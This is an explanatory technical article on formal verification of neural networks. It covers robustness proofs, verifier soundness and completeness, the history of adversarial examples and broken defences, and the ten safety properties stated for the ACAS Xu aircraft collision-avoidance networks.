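# Formal verification of neural networks: proving robustness to adversarial perturbation and the properties of aircraft controllers

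## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, or finding an input in that set on which it fails. Proofs about software go back to at least 1949, when Alan Turing wrote one showing that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that proofs about both programs and neural networks still follow Turing's pattern of splitting the program into single instructions, proving a fact about each one, and combining the facts.

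A neural network is also a program, and in some ways a simple one, since it does little more than multiply, add and compare numbers. But a training algorithm, not a programmer, sets its parameters, often millions of them, adjusting them until the network does well on example data. Nobody can tell by reading the parameters how the network will behave on an input outside the examples. A second difficulty is that no mathematical definition exists of a picture that shows a cat, whereas Turing could check his routine against the definition of a factorial. Albarghouthi therefore considers full correctness an unrealistic goal, which leaves the task of proving narrower properties that a good network should have.

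Two such requirements shaped the field. One is that an image classifier should give the same answer after any small change to the pixels, a concern since researchers discovered in 2013 that changes too small to see can make a network misclassify an image. The other is that a network steering an aircraft away from other traffic should never give certain kinds of wrong advice.

### The network as a function

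Most of the research concerns feed-forward networks, in which values pass from input to output through successive layers, without loops. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. If h₀ stands for the input x, then layer i computes

hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

which is, apart from the choice of letters, the equation that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use. The matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, with one row per neuron, and each entry in the row sets how strongly one number from the previous layer counts. The vector bᵢ holds the biases, a constant for each neuron. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, z): it passes positive values and replaces negative ones by zero, for each neuron separately. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so that the final scores can be negative. Once training has fixed the weights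 and biases, the network is an ordinary function f, and the same input always gives the same output.

Without ReLUs, a network's layers would collapse into one matrix and one constant, so it could represent only linear functions. Each ReLU adds a bend at zero but is linear on either side, and nearly every exact proof method exploits this. If we fix whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, and the whole network again reduces to one matrix and one constant. The inputs that produce a given pattern of signs form a region with flat sides, because each neuron contributes one linear inequality. A different pattern gives a different region and a different linear function. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) defines a piecewise-linear network as one whose input set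 splits into polyhedra, with the network linear on each. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, although many may never occur.

A toy network, small enough to work out by hand, shows the pieces and will serve later to compare proof methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) begins its worked example with the same two neurons. The possible inputs fill a square, with z₁ equal to zero along one diagonal and z₂ equal to zero along the other. The diagonals divide the square into four triangles. In the right-hand triangle both neurons are positive and y = 2x₁. In the upper triangle only z₁ is positive, so y = x₁ + x₂, and in the lower one only z₂ is positive, so y = x₁ − x₂. In the left-hand triangle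 both ReLUs output zero, so y = 0.

### Properties

A property is a requirement of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes it as an implication: if the input x lies in a set 𝒳, then the output f(x) lies in a set 𝒴. The toy network's property is that y never exceeds 2.5 for any input in the square, so 𝒳 is the square and 𝒴 is all numbers up to 2.5.

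For an image classifier the standard property is local robustness. Take an image x₀ whose right class is c, and a number ε, the perturbation radius. The property is

if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j

where f_j(x) is the score that the network gives to class j. The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞, the ℓ∞ norm of the difference, is the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, independently of all the others. The input set is therefore a box with one dimension per pixel. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, that makes 784 dimensions. Other norms allow other kinds of change, but ℓ∞ is popular partly because it leads to linear constraints, as Liu and colleagues note. The word "local" matters as well: a proof around one image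 of a 7 gives no information about the next image of a 7.

The aircraft rule also pairs a set of inputs with a condition on the output. Katz and colleagues worked on the ACAS Xu networks, 45 small networks made as an early prototype of collision-avoidance logic for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter, scores five possible advisories and recommends the one with the lowest score. The input set for one rule contains every encounter in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with the aircraft moving at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The output condition is that "clear of conflict", the advisory to carry on as before, does not have the lowest score.

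The robustness property and the aircraft rule both consist mathematically of a box of inputs and some comparisons between outputs, so the same tools can handle both. Anyone can generate a robustness property for any classifier and any image by choosing an ε, without knowing what the images are for. But writing the aircraft rule requires an understanding of encounters between aircraft.

### Why tests cannot settle the matter

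A test runs the network on one allowed input. If the output breaks the property, that input is a counterexample, and the property is false. Otherwise, the test shows only that the property holds for that input. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

More tests do not close the gap, because for any finite list of test inputs there is a network that passes every one and still breaks the property in between. Three ReLUs are enough to build it. With a single input x, the function

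ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − d) + ReLU(x − a − 2d)

is zero everywhere except for a tent-shaped spike between a and a + 2d, and a large weight on the output makes the spike as tall as one likes. Place it between two neighbouring test points and no test will notice. Testing can form part of a proof if one also has a limit on how fast the output can change between the points, but that limit is itself a claim about every input and needs its own proof.

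Testing every possible image is infeasible, even though the number is finite because each pixel in a stored image takes one of a few hundred values. Singh and colleagues give the arithmetic for MNIST. Even if each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to check, a number with 237 digits.

An attack, meaning a deliberate search for adversarial examples, finds failures much more effectively than random testing, but an attack that finds none does not prove that none exist. Bunel and colleagues stress that a verifier has to show that no counterexample can exist.

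For the toy network, such a proof takes a few lines. ReLU is convex, which means that the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Since z₁ and z₂ are linear in the inputs, ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) are convex functions of x₁ and x₂, and so is their sum y. Every point of the square is a weighted average of the four corners, so by convexity y at that point is at most the same weighted average of its values at the corners. The largest value of y on the square is therefore the largest of its values at the four corners.

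| x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, so the property y ≤ 2.5 holds with 0.5 to spare. The convexity argument covers the infinitely many inputs that were not tried, which testing alone could not do.

Checking only the corners of the input region is not a reliable way to find the maximum output of a real network. The method relies on the ReLUs entering the output with positive weights, which makes the output convex, but trained networks also have many negative weights. For example, the network y = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, outputs 0 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 in the middle. Even where convexity holds, the box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, which is too many to check.

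### Searching for a violation

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to decide whether the property holds. Most verifiers do this by searching for a violation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) formulates the property as a statement about all x in 𝒳, and the verifier looks for an x in 𝒳 that violates it. For the toy network, the verifier looks for values that meet all of these constraints at once: both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the three equations above hold, and y > 2.5. If such values exist, the constraints are satisfiable (SAT), and the values of x₁ and x₂ are a counterexample. If none exist, the constraints are unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the property holds.

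The vocabulary comes from logic solvers, and "unsatisfiable" is the desired result because it means that no input violates the property. VNN-LIB, the field's common language for properties, also expresses a property as a query for a violation. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) recently formalized the language. Turning a requirement into its violation changes its form. "The right digit outscores all nine others" becomes "at least one of the nine others scores as high as the right digit", which is nine cases joined by "or". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the older VNN-LIB because users had to do this negation by hand, and because a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics filled a couple of thousand lines of file.

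The search can also be written as a minimisation of the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the smallest margin over the input set is positive, the classifier is robust there, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues show that any combination of linear conditions on the output can be checked from the sign of one such minimum. For the toy network, the margin is 2.5 − y, and its minimum is 0.5.

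### Three possible answers

A verifier can return "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown". Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick check for a proof, so it matters most that the verifier is right when it returns "proved".

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Even a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves a true property or finds a counterexample to a false one. Usage varies a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also counts a false counterexample as a breach of soundness, while Liu and colleagues treat it as a failure of completeness.

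Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a guaranteed upper bound on the output instead of its exact maximum, which takes much less computation. Suppose such a verifier can guarantee only that the toy network's y is at most 3. It then has to return "unknown" when asked whether y can exceed 2.5, even though y never does. A complete verifier would eventually prove this, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. In practice, every complete verifier runs under a time limit and sometimes hits it.

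A wrong answer from a verifier is much worse than no answer, and the scoring of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

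### The questions of the field

Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem, and the term covers several different problems. One is deciding which properties to prove. Albarghouthi, among others, thinks stating the right property is harder than verifying it. The inputs a network will meet in use are a small part of all possible inputs, and usually nobody can define that part exactly. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, researchers therefore settle for small regions around the examples in a dataset, and the proofs don't cover inputs outside those regions.

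The size of networks also makes verification hard. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, and image classifiers can be far larger. Much of the field's history is a search for ways to avoid checking these patterns one by one. Another approach is to train the network so that proofs about it are easier. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives no reason to expect robustness, because robustness concerns inputs that are not in the training data.

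The verifier itself can be wrong, since it is a complicated program with bugs of its own. Roy and colleagues also observe that verifiers often treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, although computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Verifiers are difficult to check because the right answer to a hard verification problem is generally unknown. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) addresses this by constructing problems whose answers follow from mathematical analysis, without using a verifier.

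Finally, a network is usually one part of a larger system, and the purpose of verifying it is to help show that the system behaves correctly. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advisories that the ACAS Xu networks give. They left for later work whether an aircraft that follows those advisories avoids a collision.

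## First proofs on tiny networks and the discovery of adversarial examples, 2010 to 2016

In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, reported what they believed was the first formal verification of a function that a machine had learned from data. Their network predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis. It had six inputs (the angles of the arm's joints), one hidden layer of three neurons, and one output in metres. They trained it on 141 examples from a simulator, all with the hand between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The property to be verified was that the prediction stays within a chosen range for every allowed combination of joint angles.

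The hidden neurons used the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, instead of the ReLU. No general algorithm can decide every formula containing such functions, so Pulina and Tacchella approximated the curve with intervals. They divided the horizontal axis into pieces of length p and replaced the function's value on each piece with an interval of height p/4. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over one piece and the interval always contains the true value. The rest of the calculation only adds and scales intervals, which an existing logic solver, HySAT, could handle.

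Every output of the real network lies inside the interval that the boxes produce, so if the solver proves that the intervals stay within the range, the real network does too. Later researchers call this replacement a relaxation because it includes every behaviour of the network and possibly others. With p = 0.5, each box is 0.125 high, and if the three neurons each had an output weight of 1, the boxes alone would add 0.375 metres of uncertainty to the prediction. The solver may then report a violation that never occurs in the real network, known as a spurious counterexample.

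Pulina and Tacchella's program, NeVer, ran the real network on each reported violation. If the network did violate the property, the search ended. Otherwise the program divided p by 1.1 and tried again with smaller boxes. The counterexample triggered this refinement but did not guide it, because all the boxes shrank equally, regardless of where the false violation occurred.

The program proved a range of ±0.6 metres in one round, taking less than a second. Proving ±0.575 took 11 rounds and about six seconds, and for ±0.55 the program found a real counterexample in round 12. The work was hardest near the boundary between ranges that hold and ranges that don't, where even slight imprecision in the boxes leaves the answer undecided. Pulina and Tacchella wanted a range of ±0.35, but the narrowest they could prove was 64% wider.

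Ordinary validation had given little sign of this. The network's typical error on examples held out from training was 0.024 metres, and the largest was 0.123. At one input found by the solver, the simulator put the hand at 0.17 metres and the network predicted 0.484. That input was added to the training data with its correct answer, and the network was retrained. A second round with another such input produced a network that NeVer could prove safe for ±0.355. Ten comparison networks, which got a random extra example in the second round instead, reached ±0.4 at best. Retraining did not always help, and sometimes a new network failed to meet bounds that the old one had met.

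Greater precision made the solver much slower. For a network with three hidden neurons and the easy range of ±0.65, it needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and almost 27 hours with p = 0.005. Katz and colleagues put the limit of this approach, including Pulina and Tacchella's follow-up work, at 20 hidden neurons.

### Changes too small to see

The robustness requirement for image classifiers came from a separate line of research. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little one has to change an image x before a network assigns it to some chosen wrong class l. They wrote this as an optimisation problem over the change r:

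minimise ‖r‖₂ such that the network assigns x + r to class l, and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is small when the network gives class l a high probability, and the constant c sets how much weight the size of the change gets. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses the slope of this sum to reduce it, and repeated the search for different values of c. This finds a small change that misleads the network, but not necessarily the smallest one.

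They tried this on small networks for MNIST digits, on AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and on a network with about a billion parameters, trained on some 10 million YouTube images. The method worked on every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, and in the published examples it classified all the altered photographs as ostriches.

For MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Adversarial distortion averaging about 0.06 cut the accuracy of two networks, each with two hidden layers, from 100% to zero on their training images. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same networks, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. A very heavily regularised linear classifier failed only when the distortion reached 0.14, but it got 20% of ordinary test images wrong.

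The changes also caused errors in other networks, though not often when the changes were small. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. A network trained on one half misclassified 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. Adversarial examples were therefore not just an accident of one training run. An attacker without access to a network could also train a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original.

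### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might sit in extremely rare pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed something simpler. A neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, giving w·x. Adding a change η to the image adds w·η to this sum. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the way to raise the sum most is to move every pixel by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The increase is then

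ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If their weights are all 0.1 or −0.1 and each pixel changes by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, each adds only 0.01 to the weighted sum, but together they add 7.84. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and their total would typically be about 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. The aligned change is therefore 28 times as large. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 inputs, it is about 518.

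ReLU networks are linear only region by region, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers deliberately keep networks close to linear because such networks are easier to train. They tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes very little computation. It computes once how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. At ε = 0.25, people can still read MNIST digits easily, but the error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

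This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, and a change only needs to point in roughly the right direction. When the deeper network and a linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues did not think linearity explained every shared mistake. Theorists are still studying why adversarial examples exist, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

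### Attack and proof

Let ρ be the distance from an image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance d shows that ρ is at most d, but a failed attack gives no bound on ρ. A proof of local robustness with radius ε shows that ρ is at least ε. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) drew this distinction between attacks and proofs. They added that proofs were much harder to obtain and that every attempt until then had relied on approximations.

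Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested one way to get a lower limit. For each layer, one can compute a constant that limits how much the layer magnifies any change to its input, and the product of these constants limits how much the whole network does. If the product is small enough, no adversarial example can exist nearby. But the constants for AlexNet's eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps. If the right class leads by 10 points, this guarantees only that changes with a Euclidean length below about 0.00001 are harmless. The guarantee is sound but useless in practice, because changing a single pixel by one of its 255 steps is hundreds of times more than that.

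Without useful lower limits, researchers judged defences by whether known attacks failed, and defensive distillation shows how badly this could go wrong. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network normally, then trained a second network of the same size on the first one's probabilities instead of the labels. During training they divided the scores by a "temperature" T, as high as 100, before turning them into probabilities, then set T back to 1 afterwards. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In July 2016 Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

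That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defense in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. With a modified version of the original attack, they made the network assign a wrong class of their choice to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Training had divided the scores by 100, so the network learned to make them about 100 times larger. With T back at 1, the probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded their gradients to zero, which is why earlier gradient-based attacks had failed. Dividing the scores by 100 again restored the gradients.

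Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change which one is highest, so it cannot move an adversarial example any further away. In their follow-up paper, Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that succeeded on every distilled network and every image they tried. The earlier figure of 0.45% was therefore due almost entirely to the weakness of the earlier attack. On MNIST, the stronger attacks needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.18 with distillation and 0.16 without.

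Other defences besides distillation failed too. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) noted in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* that attacks had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted for a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. The practical argument for verification is that a proof rules out adversarial examples in a region, whatever attack somebody invents next. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) also made this argument in *DeepSafe*.

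### Linear programs in a single region

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) had also noticed the problem of judging a defence by the attack it was built against. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, they wanted a measure of ρ that did not depend on any particular attack. They first wrote the whole network as a set of constraints, in which each ReLU contributes an "or" between its two cases. A large network has too many combinations of these cases for an exact solution to be tractable.

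They ran the network on the original image, noted whether each ReLU's input was positive or negative, and allowed only images that kept all of these signs. This removes every "or" and makes the network linear on those images. Finding the nearest one with a different class is then a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints and can be solved quickly with existing solvers. They also started with few constraints and added others only when a solution violated them, which cut the time per MNIST image from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

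The toy network from the previous section illustrates the loss. Suppose the search starts at x₁ = −0.2, x₂ = 0, in the left-hand triangle where both ReLUs output zero, and looks for the nearest point at which y reaches 0.1. Because y is zero throughout that triangle, the linear program finds no such point. But increasing each input by just 0.15, to x₁ = −0.05 and x₂ = 0.15, crosses into the upper triangle and gives y = 0.1.

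Because of the restriction, the linear program can miss close adversarial examples, but any it finds are real. The estimate of ρ is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as is the result of an attack. Bastani and colleagues also considered only the class with the second-highest score, which can raise the estimate further. They described their restriction as in some sense the opposite of a relaxation. Pulina and Tacchella's boxes are a relaxation that adds behaviours, so a violation may be false, but finding none is a proof. The linear program leaves behaviours out, so finding no violation proves nothing beyond the one region it covers.

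The linear program was still an effective attack. With changes limited to 20 of the 255 grey levels per pixel, it found adversarial examples for 7.15% of MNIST test images on a network called LeNet, compared with 1.32% for the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues and one image in 10,000 for the fast gradient sign method. Bastani and colleagues then trained LeNet further on the L-BFGS examples. This lowered the share of images vulnerable to L-BFGS from 1.32% to 0.99%, but the share vulnerable to the linear program fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%. They described the network as having "overfit" to one attack. Training on examples from the linear program lowered that program's success rate to 5.03%, but on a larger network for CIFAR-10 the same method lowered it only from 61.5% to 59.6%.

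A proof of local robustness has to cover every region that the box around an image touches. In 2016, Huang, Kwiatkowska, Wang and Wu attempted such a proof by replacing the box with a finite set of points and checking those points layer by layer. As Katz and colleagues pointed out, the result holds only if the finite set represents all the other points in the box.

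## The aircraft collision-avoidance networks and their ten properties

The ACAS Xu networks, which became the field's standard example, began as a way to save memory.

Large commercial aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). ACAS X is the family of systems designed to succeed it, and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. American flight rules expect pilots to see and avoid other traffic. *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), from EUROCAE, the European body that sets standards for aviation electronics, explains that an unmanned aircraft needs some other way to do this.

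### From a decision process to a table

TCAS chooses its advice by following a large set of rules. ACAS X instead uses a table computed in advance (Holland, 2013). The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which the next state depends on the current state, the chosen action and chance (Kochenderfer, 2010). The next state is partly random because pilots do not always respond as expected and aircraft do not follow perfectly predictable paths.

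The designers assign costs to outcomes, with a high cost for a near collision and a lower one for an alert that disturbs the flight. The table's entry for state s and advisory a is the total cost to expect if the system gives that advisory now and the best ones afterwards. In its simplest form,

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′, P is the probability of reaching it, and the minimum is over the next advisory a′. Dynamic programming, a standard method for such problems, fills in these values before any flight. In the air, the system looks up the costs for the current state and chooses the advisory with the lowest.

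The horizontal part of ACAS Xu has five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" for 3 degrees per second, at which a full circle takes two minutes. Seven variables describe the state:

| Variable | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ρ | distance to the other aircraft, the intruder |
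| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own |
| v_own | speed of the aircraft |
| v_int | speed of the intruder |
| τ | time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | previous advisory |

The table stores five costs for each of 120 million combinations of these values. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB, even after the table's designers reduced it by a factor of 180. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) considered this too large for certified avionics and estimated that anything below 120 MB would fit on existing equipment. Modern computers can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

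### Compressing the table

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two ways to shrink the table. One was to merge nearly identical parts, but even the version that lost the most detail needed 172.7 MB. The other was to train a neural network to reproduce the table, with the seven variables as inputs and the five costs as outputs. That network had about 600,000 parameters and needed 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the original table's size.

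Training used the table's values at every grid point as targets. The usual loss is the squared error, but a small error can change the advice when two advisories have similar costs. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" a cost of 10.0 and "weak left" a cost of 10.2. A network that outputs 10.15 and 10.05 recommends the wrong advisory, although each value is off by only 0.15. A network that outputs 9.85 and 10.35 has the same squared error but recommends the right one.

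Julian and Lopez's team therefore made the loss asymmetric. The new loss multiplies the penalty when the network overestimates the cost of the table's best advisory or underestimates the cost of any other. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times as large, because every state has one best advisory and four others. With this loss, the network matched the table's turning advisories in 90 to 94% of cases, compared with 72 to 74% with ordinary squared error.

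The network outputs a cost for each advisory instead of only naming the best one, because the system needs these costs to account for its imperfect sensors. The system represents the current state as several weighted estimates and chooses the advisory with the lowest weighted total cost. It can also add up the costs for several intruders.

In about 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had a lower probability of a near mid-air collision than the table it had learned from (1.27 versus 1.55 per 10,000 encounters) and alerted in a smaller share of encounters (53.1% versus 55.5%). For a state between grid points, the table uses the nearest one, so its advice changes in jumps. The network's advice changes more smoothly, and it sometimes alerts earlier. But Julian and colleagues noted that their simulations concentrated on near misses, and that the reduction in alerts might not hold for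 a wider range of encounters.

### From one network to 45

The single network took about 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. This was a serious drawback, since the system may have to handle 30 intruders and evaluate hundreds of states within a second. Removing the least important connections did not help enough, because the errors had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were gone.

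The solution was to divide the table among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and τ. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the grid has nine values of τ: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. The system evaluates only the network that matches the current situation, so each network needs just the five remaining variables as inputs. In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

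With 50 ReLUs in each layer, a network has 13,305 weights and biases. All 45 networks together have about 600,000, which fit in less than 3 MB. Julian and colleagues describe a slightly smaller design with 45 ReLUs per layer, so the two papers' networks are apparently different versions. Their 2018 paper also reverses the sign of the scores, so the highest score is best.

Splitting the table solved the speed problem, but the first set of small networks was less safe than the table. In a new test with 10 million simulated encounters and an updated table, the near-collision probability rose from 1.47 per 10,000 with the table to 1.85 with the networks. Julian and colleagues traced part of the increase to a penalty in the table that discouraged the system from ending an alert too early. The penalty applied only when the two aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, and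 it changed the score abruptly by 15 points or more. ReLU networks are continuous functions, so they fit such a jump poorly, and training them to fit it also made the scores elsewhere less accurate.

They removed the penalty from the training data and had the software add it to the network's output with an explicit formula. They also trained the networks to allow for other adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight. The near-collision probability then fell to 1.45 per 10,000, slightly better than the table's, although advisories reversed direction in 3.1% of encounters instead of 2.7%. In a system of this design, the advisory depends on the adjusted scores, so a proof about the network's raw output does not by itself establish which advisory the aircraft receives.

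### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer, stated ten properties for the 45 networks and checked them in 2017 with their new solver, Reluplex. They wanted to show that the system gives no unnecessary turning advice, gives consistent advice within a region, and does not advise strong turns when the aircraft are far from losing vertical separation.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks |
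| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The intruder is distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | All 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score | The 36 whose previous advisory was a turn |
| 3 | The intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | 42 |
| 4 | The intruder is close, directly ahead and flying the same way, but more slowly | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | 42 |
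| 5 | The intruder is near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" has the lowest score | Previous advisory "clear of conflict", τ = 0 |
| 6 | The intruder is sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score | Previous advisory "clear of conflict", τ = 0 |
| 7 | Vertical separation is large | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | Previous advisory "clear of conflict", τ = 100 |
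| 8 | Vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" has the lowest score | Previous advisory "weak left", τ = 100 |
| 9 | An intruder is nearby, although the previous advisory was "weak right" | "Strong left" has the lowest score | Previous advisory "weak right", τ = 5 |
| 10 | The intruder is far away | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score | Previous advisory "strong left", τ = 20 |

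Properties 3 and 4 leave out the three networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and τ is 60, 80 or 100 seconds. This is probably because an aircraft may not need to turn to avoid an intruder directly ahead if the two will stay at safely different heights for another minute.

Property 1 has this input set, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second, and both angles free to take any value:

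ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60

Property 1 applies when the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and almost stationary compared with the aircraft. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. This is a weak requirement because it limits one score without comparing it with the others. A network could meet it and still order a strong turn, if the turn had a lower score. Property 2 is also weak, since it only prevents "clear of conflict" from being the worst of the five options.

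Property 4 does restrict the advisory. Its input set is

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ = 0, v_own ≥ 1,000, 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800

with angles in radians. The intruder is almost straight ahead and has exactly the same heading. The aircraft is gaining on it by at least 200 feet per second, so it would close the gap in nine seconds or less. The network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score, but any of the four turns satisfies the property.

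Property 5 goes further and demands one particular turn, though only from a single network:

250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.141592 + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400, 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400

Angles are measured anticlockwise, so the intruder is between 11 and 23 degrees to the left. Its heading is within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the aircraft's. "Strong right" must have the lowest score.

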